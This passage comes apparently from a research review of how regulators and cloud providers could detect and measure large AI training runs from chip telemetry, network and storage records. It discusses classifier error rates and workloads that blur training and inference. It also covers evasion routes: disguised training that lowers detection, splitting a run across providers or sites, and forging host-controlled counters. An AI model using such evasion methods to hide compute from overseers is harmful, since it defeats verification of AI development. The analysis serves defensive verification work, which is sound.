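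Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the collection contains no service with many simultaneous users, which is a more serious gap for telling training from serving. The false-alarm rate of 3.06% comes from simpler inference programs and from work such as mining and video processing, so it could be higher or lower on a busy chatbot.

That rate also comes from a small number of programs. Rahman and Tajdari count 40 inference programs and either 16 or 19 others, depending on the passage. If each program supplied the same number of windows, one that the forest always mislabelled would account for more than half of the false alarms. The categories for all programs add up to 152 in the text and 149 in a table, but elsewhere they give the total as 162. The number of runs is consistent, so the accuracy figures may be unaffected, but it is unclear exactly how varied the work was.

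The runs were also short, averaging just under three minutes. Several features describe how a program starts, including the change in memory use during the first 30 seconds and the time until memory use levels off. A frontier run may last months, and a verifier who starts recording partway through would miss the start. The forest would then have to classify the run from the other features, and its accuracy without the start-up phase is unknown.

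Rahman and Tajdari's explanation of how the forest recognises training on several GPUs also conflicts with their data. They write that the forest learned to detect the all-gathers and reduce-scatters that the GPUs send over NVLink. But their two traffic counters cover only the connection to the host computer, and they list NVLink traffic as a signal that a future monitor could add.

The forest might have detected the exchanges indirectly, for example through changes in power while the chips waited for data. It might also have relied on something unrelated, such as how much memory the programs occupied. Refitting it without certain counters would help show which signals it used.

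### Which features carried the decision

Rahman and Tajdari don't publish a ranking of the features. The chart they cite for feature importance shows detection rates instead. The design of their classifier gives some indication of which features matter most.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose a version with two forests. One uses every feature to decide whether the work is AI at all, and relies heavily on levels such as peak memory use and power. The other decides between training and inference using only features such as variability, periodicity and autocorrelation. They left out the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed so that this forest wouldn't memorise how much power or memory particular models use on particular chips.

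This choice is hard to reconcile with their argument that training's higher energy use is the hardest sign for an operator to avoid. They say cumulative energy was one of the features that helped with difficult cases, but in a window of fixed length it is just average power multiplied by time, so it is another measure of power level. The forest that separates training from inference apparently doesn't use it. If that forest works well, it relies on how the readings change rather than on training's higher energy use.

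The results for short windows suggest that levels matter more in the main test, which appears to use a single forest with all 166 features. A five-second window contains only five readings, too few to compute an autocorrelation over 5, 10 or 20 seconds or to find a slow cycle, yet accuracy was 98.15%. The forest probably relied mainly on levels and short-term variation, which would work well when the fitting data include other runs of the same program.

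Variation was also important in the recordings of Tang and colleagues. They took one minute from each recording, with seven measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled about nine times a second. They reduced each minute to 28 numbers: the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each of the 21 pairs. A random forest using these numbers was 93.0% accurate on minutes from the middle of a job, compared with 89.8% using a compressed version of all the readings.

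Tang and colleagues also ranked the 28 numbers with XGBoost. The top three were the covariance of GPU and CPU utilisation, the variance of GPU utilisation and the variance of power. The first is puzzling because the seven readings don't include CPU utilisation. Tang and colleagues may have meant memory utilisation, which is one of the seven.

The same forest was only 81.8% accurate on the first minute of a job. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs start alike because they all load and prepare data. Start-up may still help to separate training from inference, as Rahman and Tajdari assume in their choice of memory features. The jobs in the MIT collection were all training jobs, and the task was to identify which of 26 types of model each was training. The features useful for that task may not be the ones that distinguish training from serving.

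### Where the labels come from

A random forest needs labelled recordings to learn from. Rahman and Tajdari ran the programs themselves, so they knew what each one did. Tang and colleagues likewise labelled jobs that ran well-known models. These labels are reliable, but the mix of programs reflects the researchers' choices rather than what customers run.

Weakley, Michael and colleagues, in *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, recorded what users ran at Indiana University and analysed 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs between July 2020 and March 2023. To identify the AI jobs, they needed software logs, project descriptions and a panel of experts who sorted 645 applications by hand. About 99% of the AI runs were Python scripts, and a log entry for a Python script doesn't by itself show whether the script trains a model or runs one.

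These jobs kept the GPUs much less busy than a typical test program would. About 53% never used the GPUs they had requested, and the average GPU utilisation of the rest was 26%. A classifier fitted to programs that run continuously could therefore make unexpected errors on a shared research cluster. A large commercial data centre probably has fewer idle jobs, because its customers pay for the time.

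Rahman and Tajdari cite both studies as evidence that telemetry can separate AI from other computing, but neither study tested this. The MIT collection had only AI training jobs, and Weakley and colleagues didn't build a classifier. Rahman and Tajdari's own results are therefore much better evidence for the claim than either study.

### Finer counters

More detailed counters can reveal more about a computation, but reading them may slow it down. In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used Nsight Compute, an Nvidia developer tool for analysing individual kernels. Their system checks whether a company that offers a language model is running one of the size it claims. They tested it only on inference, so the results don't show whether the same counters would distinguish inference from training.

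To check a claimed minimum size, the system searches for a smaller model consistent with the counter readings. If it finds one, the claim fails. The tests in sept-usc's *Wave*, the code released with the paper, include claims 25% below the model's actual size, which should pass, and claims 25% above it, which should fail.

According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave uses 24 counters, is 87% to 93% accurate and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute computation would take 13 to 54 minutes. No commercial service could run like that continuously, but occasional checks might be practical, since the released tests generate only two tokens at a time.

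Rahman and Tajdari suggest adding two readings from Nvidia's data-centre monitoring software, tensor-core activity and NVLink traffic, to their nine counters. Tensor-core activity would show how much matrix arithmetic a chip is doing, and NVLink traffic would directly show data exchanges between chips in one server. They haven't tested either addition.

Computing centres may also need to change their monitoring to collect these readings. Weakley and colleagues initially judged the data-centre software too intrusive for their production systems and used the standard management software instead. In their survey, eight computing centres tracked GPU utilisation, but only one used the data-centre software. The survey was small and dates from before the recent growth in AI data centres, so commercial operators may be better equipped.

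## Workloads that blur the line

Researchers have tested their detectors mostly on programs that either train a model or do something unrelated. Many real workloads fall in between. Some mix text generation with weight updates, and others keep thousands of chips as busy as a training run does without changing any weights.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning, coding or use of tools after its main training. The model answers a set of prompts, usually several times each, and an automatic check scores the answers. The developer's software then changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, a paper from Nvidia (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), describes four phases in each round.

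1. The current model generates answers, as it would for users.
2. A forward pass over the finished answers works out how likely the model was to write each token.
3. The chips train on the answers, with the usual forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update.
4. The new weights go to the copies of the model that generate text.

Generation and training can take turns on the same chips or run on separate pools of chips. Separate pools can also take turns in each round, or they can run at the same time. If they run at the same time, the model trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself.

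Generation takes most of the time when answers are long. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *BatchGen* (2026) reports a share of 60% to 80%. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found a similar range in earlier studies and noted that the share is lower when answers are short.

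The split of chips between generation and training varies more. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, tallied the compute used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Generation took 64% of all GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning, and 69% in the final runs. *QUEST* (2026), which trained a research agent, used 16 H100s for generation and 16 for training. *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL training system, also splits the chips equally by default. Sharma and colleagues limited text to 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and gave training two to four times as many GPUs as generation.

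For a model with N weights, generating a token takes about 2N operations, calculating its probability takes another 2N, and training on it takes 6N. If the developer trains once on every generated token, generation accounts for only a fifth of the operations. Its share of the time is larger because decoding uses little of a chip's peak speed and chips often wait for the longest answers to finish. Legal thresholds are set in operations, and a verifier who converted every GPU-hour to operations at the efficiency of ordinary training would overestimate the total for such a run.

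In reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generate answers can draw more power than the GPUs that update the weights. Morrison and colleagues reported about 600 watts for each generating GPU and 130 to 220 for each training GPU. The training GPUs drew less because they spent roughly 75% of their time waiting for answers. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, generation used 87% of the energy of the last training stages, which leaves at most 13% for the GPUs that updated the weights. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, small training jobs used 10% of the AI power even in the cases without a large run. A site running reinforcement learning like Olmo's could therefore look much like those cases, which their tracker should ignore.

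The rounds are also too slow for that tracker. Answers from the Olmo reasoning models averaged about 10,000 tokens, and the longest were 32,768. At 25 milliseconds per token, the speed Wu and colleagues measured in a commercial chatbot, an average answer would take over four minutes and the longest almost 14. If training waits for the longest answer, each round lasts at least that long. Training iterations within a round repeat faster, but only in short stretches.

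Reinforcement learning may leave a recognisable pattern as each round waits for its last answers. In *BatchGen*'s recordings, a few very long answers took up 30% to 80% of the generation time, during which at most one answer was active for every two GPUs. A busy inference service would fill the free capacity with new requests. A slow decline in activity across a whole group of chips, repeated in every round, would therefore suggest reinforcement learning, although no published detection method appears to use this pattern.

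Newer software removes much of this idle time. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a system that tries to move half of the generating GPUs to training partway through a round, and *CTRL* (2026) runs generation and training on the same GPUs at once. Sharma and colleagues lowered clock speeds, which cut energy use by up to 28% and slowed training only a little. A classifier that depends on power levels might need new recordings after each such change.

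The weight transfers are probably the most distinctive sign. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained a model with 235 billion weights and sent them to the generating server after every optimiser update, briefly pausing generation each time. In 16-bit format, those weights occupy 470 GB. *QUEST* sent new weights after every fourth update, or 80 times over the run. A normal service has little reason to reload its model 80 times, so repeated transfers of equal size from the same group of chips would be hard to explain as serving. Developers who train only small adapters can send much less data.

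A probe on one chip may miss the training altogether. In the final Olmo 3 runs, training chips accounted for 31% of the GPU-hours and were idle three-quarters of the time. The probability that a randomly chosen chip is training at a random moment is therefore 0.31 × 0.25, or about 8%, so even a perfect detector would correctly label the other 92% of recordings as something else.

Storage records avoid this problem, because a checkpoint's size depends on the size of the model, not on how many chips generate text. A checkpoint for a model with 32 billion weights would be about 450 GB at 14 bytes per weight. But the smaller group of training chips should fail less often, so the developer may save checkpoints less frequently.

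It is unknown how well existing detectors would recognise reinforcement learning. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning workloads among their recordings, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded none, and Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate any.

### Fine-tuning small adapters

With LoRA, the developer trains small matrices added to a frozen model. The chips still run forward and backward passes through the whole model, so they stay busy and their activity still repeats with each iteration. Wang and colleagues recorded this on four H100s running QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights in a 4-bit format. Power rose and fell with each small batch, within a longer cycle that ended in a weight update. Power also dropped close to the idle level whenever the job saved a checkpoint, and no such drops occurred during continuous serving.

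The signs that shrink are those that depend on the number of weights in training. For a model with 14 billion weights and an adapter with 140 million:

| | Full fine-tuning | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients to exchange, in 16-bit format | 28 GB | 0.28 GB |
| Data moved through memory in the optimiser update | 196 GB | 2 GB |
| Shortest time for the update on an H200 | 41 milliseconds | 0.4 milliseconds |
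| Checkpoint, at 14 bytes per trained weight | 196 GB | 2 GB |

Real updates take longer than this minimum. In some of Gargiulo and Kulp's LoRA recordings, the update filled about 1% of a five-second window, or roughly 50 milliseconds. It probably takes this long because an adapter consists of many small matrices, and starting a separate kernel for each takes time. Gargiulo and Kulp's test for a dip in the current averages over 20 milliseconds, so it can detect a 50-millisecond update. More efficient software could shorten the update and make it harder to detect.

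Ordinary LoRA doesn't seem to be a serious problem for the detectors. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector found 94% to 100% of undisguised training, and LoRA was one of the three kinds they tested. Disguised LoRA was the hardest case in both studies. Rahman and Tajdari detected 43% of it on average. Gargiulo and Kulp detected as little as 48% without the dip test, though the disguise reduced the operator's training speed by 34% to 69%.

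A small job may also share its chip with other work. System administrators can divide some Nvidia data-centre GPUs into as many as seven slices, each with its own memory and processors. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (Lipe, Karia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheduler that runs fine-tuning and inference side by side on separate slices of one GPU. A probe on the supply cable would record the combined current of all the slices.

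How much a missed adapter matters depends on the rule. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training and is so common that regulators couldn't practically track it. Most such jobs would fall below a high compute threshold, but all of them would violate an agreement that bans any further training of a model.

### Batch inference and synthetic data

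Batch inference jobs can be as large as training runs. Morrison and colleagues used AMD chips for about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3, which they estimate took slightly more energy than all the final training runs combined. Weeks of heavy power use could therefore come from inference.

Batch inference can also be cyclical, like the steady power cycle that Wang and colleagues recorded when requests started and finished together. The period depends largely on answer length. At 25 milliseconds per token, 100-token answers give a cycle of about 2.5 seconds (0.4 Hz), which is within the range that Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches, while 500-token answers give a cycle of 12.5 seconds, which is outside it.

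A meter on the building would show this cycle only if many copies of the model ran in sync. They normally have no reason to, and answers of varying length would soon put them out of sync. Jobs with inputs and outputs of fixed length are more likely to be mistaken for training. Kimpson and colleagues name two legitimate workloads that may produce a training-like cycle: bulk evaluation of models, and pools of chips that do only prefill.

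The single-chip evidence is better for batch inference than for chatbots. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no decoding, so they resemble a job that scores or labels stored documents and are a fairly direct test of that case. They don't cover batch jobs that write long answers.

Batch inference differs most clearly from training in its network and storage records. The copies of the model process different documents and have no gradients to exchange. If a server fails, the job can restart from the last stored answer, so it doesn't need a checkpoint. If a cluster runs at full load for weeks with no exchange spanning all its chips and no large periodic writes, it is probably not doing ordinary large-scale training. The verifier needs complete records to draw that conclusion.

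### Training that rarely synchronises

In ordinary training, all the chips combine their gradients in every iteration, which requires very fast links. Researchers have developed methods that need far less communication, so that groups of chips in different places can train one model together. The best known is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023.

1. Every group starts with the same weights.
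2. Each group trains on its own data for many iterations, often hundreds, without contacting the others.
3. The groups average their changes:

   average change = mean over all groups of (starting weights − group's new weights)

4. A second optimiser treats this average as a gradient and updates the shared weights, which every group then uses for the next round.

If the groups synchronise every 100 iterations instead of after each one, they exchange roughly a hundredth as much data. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed roughly 100 times less bandwidth, and gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained by groups that synchronised once every 38 minutes. That was in 2024, so developers have probably trained larger models this way since.

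The traffic between groups is easy to overlook. Ten billion weights in 16-bit format take up 20 GB, and a ring all-reduce would send at most 40 GB per group, which averages less than 18 MB a second over 38 minutes. An observer who monitors only the links between sites would see a modest transfer every half hour or so.

The usual signs of training should still appear inside each group, because every group still runs forward and backward passes, applies optimiser updates and exchanges gradients among its own chips. A group training a frontier model also can't be very small. A model with one trillion weights needs about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 16 TB in total. That would fill the memory of 200 H100s with 80 GB each, before counting intermediate results. Those 200 chips would have to exchange data across a network in every iteration, unless they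 share unusually large racks.

A meter for a whole site may record a weaker power cycle if several groups share the site. When four equal groups don't keep in step, their cycles partly cancel, and by the square-root rule the combined swing is about half as large as it would be if they were in step. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test training without regular synchronisation. The closest case in their simulation was an asynchronous run with uneven timing, which their three classifiers detected in 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings.

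A verifier mainly loses information about the size of the run. Each site appears to be running its own, smaller training job, and the computing at any one site may fall below a threshold that the whole run exceeds. The verifier would need records from all the sites to connect them. Matching checkpoint sizes and data transfer times would then suggest that the jobs belong together. Ansari notes that detection is difficult when cloud providers don't share information, and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if these methods keep scaling. It is still unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

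### Learning inside a deployed service

In continual learning, a model keeps updating its weights from the material it encounters in use. A commercial service could update the whole model or only an adapter. Running the updates on the serving chips would mix training and inference on every chip, while running them on a separate group of chips would closely resemble reinforcement learning.

The training could be a very small part of the total work. For a model with N weights, processing a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, so a service that trained on 1% of its tokens would do only about 3% more arithmetic. Its power draw would mostly follow the daily rise and fall in user demand. The training could still add up to a large amount of computation. To reach 10^26 training operations with a one-trillion-weight model, the service would have to train on about 17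 trillion tokens and, at 1%, process 1,700 trillion.

In most designs, a service that keeps updating its model's weights should produce repeated writes or transfers that a fixed model doesn't. A server that crashes can't recover the new weights by reloading the original model, so the operator has to save them, usually along with the optimiser's state. If several copies of the model are meant to give users the same service, they also need the same updates. The timing of these writes and transfers would depend on the design. Nightly updates, for example, would take weeks of records to establish as a pattern.

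The only measurements come from Rahman and Tajdari, who included online learning among their disguised workloads. On one GPU, a classifier fitted only to ordinary workloads detected 57% of it, and one also fitted to other disguised workloads detected all of it. On several GPUs, both classifiers detected at least 99%. Rahman and Tajdari didn't measure the burden on the operator. Their collection also didn't include a busy service, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would detect occasional updates within a popular chatbot.

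Continual learning also makes it harder to count a model's training compute for legal purposes. California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning in the count, so the total would keep growing for as long as the updates continued. Ansari raises the related problem that when a developer refines a model step by step, it becomes unclear what counts as a distinct model.

### Scientific computing

A large simulation that involves no AI can show several of the same signs as training. In a typical climate or fluid simulation, each chip handles one region of space. In every time step, it updates its region and exchanges the values at the edges with its neighbours. The program may also use an all-reduce to set a single number for all the chips, such as the length of the next time step. These steps can repeat regularly for weeks, and the program saves checkpoints in case of failure.

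The size and pattern of the exchanges may help distinguish them from gradient traffic. Suppose each chip holds a cube of 512 × 512 × 512 cells, with five 8-byte values per cell. That is 5.4 GB of data, but the six faces of the cube hold only 63 MB, so a chip exchanges about 1% of its data in each step, mostly with a few neighbours. In training, each chip typically exchanges gradients for all the weights it holds. Simulations that apply Fourier transforms to the whole space are harder to recognise because they need all-to-all exchanges of nearly all their data.

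Many simulations also use 64-bit numbers, which developers don't use to train language models. Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND that proposes measuring the share of multiply-and-add operations among all instructions, which is high in AI work. Both tests require access to detailed counters on the chip, and neither separates training from inference.

Existing tests include little realistic scientific work, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the programs that supercomputers actually run. Rahman and Tajdari made 65 runs of programs such as Fourier transforms and simulations of moving bodies, all on single machines, but didn't report a separate false-alarm rate for them. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw as of April 2026. Kimpson and colleagues later simulated a non-AI program, but they gave it a cycle shaped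 like that of training, so it doesn't supply the missing rate.

### Comparison of the signs

In this table, "measured" means someone has recorded the sign for that workload, at least on a small scale. "Inferred" means the sign follows from how the workload operates, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to say.

| Workload | Utilisation and power level | Training cycle in power | Collective communication | Checkpoint writes | Optimiser update |
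|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, generating chips | High, like inference (measured) | Slow rounds at most (inferred) | No gradients, but regular new weights (inferred) | None (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Reinforcement learning, training chips | Low on average, with long waits (measured) | Short stretches of iterations (inferred) | Gradient exchange in bursts (inferred) | Full size (inferred) | Present (inferred) |
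| Adapter fine-tuning | High (measured) | Present on four GPUs (measured) | Small gradient exchange (inferred) | Small (inferred) | Present but short (measured) |
| Batch inference | High and fairly steady (measured) | Similar cycle on one GPU (measured), at a whole site (unknown) | Only within each copy of the model (inferred) | None, only results (inferred) | None (inferred) |
| Rarely synchronised training | High (inferred) | Present in each group, weaker if groups share a meter (inferred) | Frequent within groups, rare between them (inferred) | Full size (inferred) | Present (inferred) |
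| Continual learning in a service | Mostly like serving (inferred) | Unknown | Repeated sharing of updates (inferred) | Repeated, with unknown timing (inferred) | Present, with unknown frequency (inferred) |
| Scientific simulation | Varies by program (measured) | Similar cycle possible (inferred), how common (unknown) | Mostly between neighbours (inferred) | Regular (measured) | None, but similar memory-heavy phases possible (inferred) |

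### Is the distinction losing its value?

Ansari argues that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, partly because a model's abilities don't all come from its main training run. A developer can improve results without further training by letting a model reason for longer or by choosing the best of many answers. Fine-tuning can add abilities with a small fraction of the original compute, and a developer can use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. If much of what makes a model dangerous comes from these methods, measuring its main training run misses a growing part of the risk.

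The other part is technical, because classifiers work only while training and inference produce different signatures. Ansari expects the two to become harder to separate as they converge. Reinforcement learning supports this view, since Morrison and colleagues describe the part that generates text as functionally identical to large-scale inference. They also found that the last training stages of their larger reasoning model used 17 times as much energy as those of the ordinary version, mainly because of the text it generated.

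By the same figures, the shift is far from complete, at least for Olmo 3. Those last stages took about 97,000 GPU-hours for the larger reasoning model, compared with 1.1 million for the base model. Reinforcement learning accounted for 17% of the project's GPU-hours, including experiments but not synthetic data. Frontier companies may use a larger share of their GPU-hours on it, so Olmo's figures are only a rough guide to theirs.

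There is also a physical reason to keep the distinction. However much text a reinforcement learning run generates, the model doesn't improve until the chips change its weights, which requires a backward pass and an optimiser update that inference lacks. The new weights also last, and a developer can copy them or a thief can steal them, whereas the benefit of longer reasoning requires extra compute for every question.

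Current law and the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed also depend on the distinction, because their thresholds apply to training. A verifier checking compliance with any of these rules has to know which chips are changing weights, even if the threshold is badly chosen.

Ansari's first argument is therefore stronger against compute thresholds than against detecting training. A weight update shows that a model has changed, but not by how much or whether the change is dangerous. An adapter that takes a few hours to train could matter more than months of ordinary training. Regulators could test what models can do, as Ansari recommends, and still want to know when a tested model's weights have changed. Rules for inference compute are much less developed, and Ansari found no comprehensive framework for them.

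## From a flagged window to a finding about a training run

A regulator needs to establish that training is taking place, which chips belong to the same run, and how much compute the run has used. Even a good classifier provides only part of this information, because it labels a short recording of one chip or one building.

### What one flag is worth

With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, about a quarter of flags are correct when one chip in a hundred is training, and about 97% when half are. Odds make it easy to work out other cases:

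odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction is 98.9 ÷ 3.06, or about 32, so a flag raises odds of 1 to 99 to 32 to 99.

A verifier can make a stronger case by waiting for several flags. Suppose a verifier using Rahman and Tajdari's classifier required flags in three of five consecutive windows, as Kimpson's monitor does, and errors were independent across windows. Non-training work would then trigger an alarm in about one in 3,700 groups of five windows, while training would almost always trigger one.

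| Share of chips that are training | Correct after one flag | Correct after three flags in five, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 79% |
| 1% | 25% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.97% |

### When repeated windows help

Errors are independent if a mistake in one window does not make a mistake in the next more likely. Suppose instead that 3.06% of ordinary workloads look so much like training that the classifier flags them in every window, and it never flags the rest. The average false-alarm rate is the same, but a second flag adds no evidence of training, because any ordinary workload flagged once is flagged every time. With one chip in a hundred training, only a quarter of the flagged chips would be training even after a thousand windows.

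Real errors fall between these extremes. Kimpson's five-second windows start one second apart, so five consecutive windows cover only nine seconds of recording, and each shares most of its readings with the next. Kimpson therefore describes the upper limits on the monitor's false-alarm rate as approximate.

Some errors also last much longer than a few windows. With the same threshold, Kimpson's method flagged 0.1% of the windows from an idle chip on one day and 9% on the next. Kimpson had set the threshold with recordings from the first day, so some flags on that day were inevitable. The gap still shows that a whole day's windows can shift together. The accumulating test that Kimpson and colleagues run over a day is also vulnerable to such a shift.

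Windows recorded days apart and under different loads are more useful than one long recording. But a simulation that resembles training today will probably still resemble it next week, so the verifier needs another kind of evidence, such as storage records or the customer's explanation, to show that it isn't training.

### From chips to jobs

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are training. Checking each chip on its own produces about 989 correct flags and 3,000 false ones, far too many to investigate separately. If the verifier can group the chips by job, the training job is easier to identify because nearly all of its chips are flagged, compared with about 3% in a serving job where errors are independent between chips.

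Errors within a job are often correlated because its chips run the same software. The classifier might wrongly flag all 5,000 chips of one service. Grouping also helps here, since inspectors can clear all 5,000 with one inquiry.

It can also reveal training that occupies few of a job's chips at any moment. In a reinforcement learning run like Olmo 3's, only about 8% of recordings show a chip training. Among 1,000 chips, that gives 79 correct flags and 28 false ones, compared with about 31 false ones for a pure serving job. The difference is far larger than chance would explain, but the verifier has to know the false-alarm rate for that particular software. A serving job with a rate of 11% rather than 3% would produce as many flags as this training run.

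Network traffic is the best guide to which chips are working on the same job, and researchers have already used flow records to group chips on a training platform. Heim and colleagues point out that traffic between two servers suggests they share a job, even when nobody can tell what the job is. The network's layout also shows which servers could work together.

A verifier also has to track a run over time, because the run may stop for a week and resume on other chips, or go through several stages that look like separate jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security hardware for AI chips, warns that a developer could present the parts of one large run as several unrelated ones. The verifier would then correctly classify each part as training from its telemetry but underestimate the size of the whole run.

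### How much compute the run used

An H100 that reaches about 40% of its peak speed does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For a run of 10^26 operations:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

That is about 32,000 chips for 90 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 takes a tenth as much, or 290,000 chip-days.

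The number of chip-days is usually easier to establish than the speed of the chips. A run of 2.9 million chip-days would total 7.4 × 10^25 operations if the chips reached 30% of their peak speed, and 1.2 × 10^26 if they reached 50%. An observer who can't measure the speed may therefore not know whether the run crossed the American threshold. Chips can also do arithmetic about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and a bill doesn't show which the customer used.

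*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's compute from allocation logs, billing records and usage data. Providers would report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls chip exports, or to accredited auditors. The calculation multiplies the number of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation, so the result depends heavily on the definition of utilisation. If a provider used Nvidia's GPU utilisation counter for a busy chip working at 40% of its peak, it would overstate the compute by a factor of about 2.5.

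Recomputing intermediate results also inflates the count. As a remedy, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests estimating all the operations from measurements and having the agreement limit how many an operator may carry out for each operation the model needs. With a limit of 1.5, an operator who declared a run of 6 × 10^25 operations could carry out at most 9 × 10^25.

A verifier can also work by subtraction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adding up the declared uses that inspectors have checked and comparing the sum with what the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 60,000 H100s, which provide 5.4 million chip-days in 90 days. If inspectors confirm that serving fully occupied the chips for 3.6 million of these, 1.8 million remain. At 40% of peak, the chips could have carried out 6.2 × 10^25 operations in that time. That rules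 out a run above the American threshold in this period but not one above the European threshold. The verifier doesn't need to recognise training to use this method, but must check most of the site's work.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives a weak bound on hidden computation from power readings alone. According to Kimpson, re-running the declared work as well sharply tightens that bound.

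All of these methods measure what chips did, whereas the legal thresholds apply to a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes connecting the two with a dedicated processor that would attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts from the finished weights back to the random numbers the run started with, and add up the computation they record. The companion paper on technical options estimates that a log covering a million separate sources would take up only about 30 MB. Both papers describe hardware that today's chips don't have.

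### What cloud providers can already infer

Cloud providers can make a rough estimate without new hardware. Heim and colleagues sorted the available records by what providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify them.

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, address, payment card | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
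| Cluster measurements | Power, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server measurements | Activity of arithmetic units, memory bandwidth | Some do | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| The workload itself | Code, data, settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records show which few customers have enough chips to train a large model. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can show whether machines elsewhere were used for the same work.

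Heim and colleagues propose a way for providers to determine what workload ran on the chips. The provider would start with the few types of cluster that can train a frontier model efficiently, record known workloads on each, and build a classifier from the recordings. It would then verify the identity of every customer on such a cluster, ask what the customer intends to run, and compare the answer with the classifier's result. Staff would follow up if the two disagreed or the classifier was unsure.

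This procedure suits the base rates because it never relies on a flag alone. A false alarm leads to a question for the customer before anyone contacts a regulator. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably recognise large-scale training and inference this way. They based this on interviews and on studies of much smaller jobs.

### Runs that span several providers

A single provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over several of its own data centres, because it has records from all of them. When a run is split between several providers, each has records of only its own part.

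Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a frontier run to stay below a threshold would be impractical. They expect each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were just above the compute used to train today's models, a developer would have to split the next run across more than ten providers to keep each share below it, and few companies can supply that many chips.

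The argument works for a run of 10^27 operations and a threshold of 10^26, but not for runs just above the threshold. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations needs only three providers. The argument also assumes that lawmakers keep raising the threshold as models grow.

Providers can partly address this by tracking the rate of computation as well as the total. Suppose a customer uses 60,000 chips for 30 days at each of three providers in turn. Each provider counts about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. But at that rate the customer would reach the threshold in 48 days, so a provider tracking the rate would have reason to ask questions. Heim and colleagues recommend recording both figures for this reason.

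Even if all three ask, they may not be able to tell whether they hosted one run or three. Two accounts under different names may belong to the same developer, and a meter on outgoing traffic records the amount of data but not its content. Providers could compare records, but these are commercially sensitive, and Heim and colleagues warn that sharing them might raise problems under competition law. Even for a single run, if each provider has an independent 90% chance of recognising its share as training, the chance that all three do is only 73%.

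### Whose readings can be trusted

A cloud provider can trust its own counters, but a regulator may have reason to doubt the provider. Many leading developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to their cloud provider. Heim and colleagues argue that these arrangements create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they call for outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection.

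Rahman and Tajdari list what an outside verifier would need before relying on an owner's counters:

- The monitoring software has to read the counters by a route that the owner can't tamper with.
- A key built into the hardware has to sign each reading, and the system has to reject old readings that someone sends again.
- The chip has to check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software or its classifier.

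Current chips don't meet this standard, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). Even the H100 keeps no sealed log, and whoever controls the host computer can reset, suppress or forge its counters. The paper adds that researchers have repeatedly broken the secure enclaves in ordinary processors, and have broken Nvidia's equivalent at low cost.

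New chips could do better, but rival states might not trust them either. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

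The verifier's own sensors avoid this problem, but researchers have tested the current probe only on single chips and the building detector only in simulation.

### Timed puzzles

Monfared and colleagues ask whether a verifier could learn anything if it trusted neither the chip nor the host computer. In their approach, the verifier sends the chip a puzzle with fresh random numbers and measures how long the answer takes. A chip that is busy with other work answers more slowly. They tested four kinds of task:

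- searching for a number that meets a condition, which many parts of the chip can do at once
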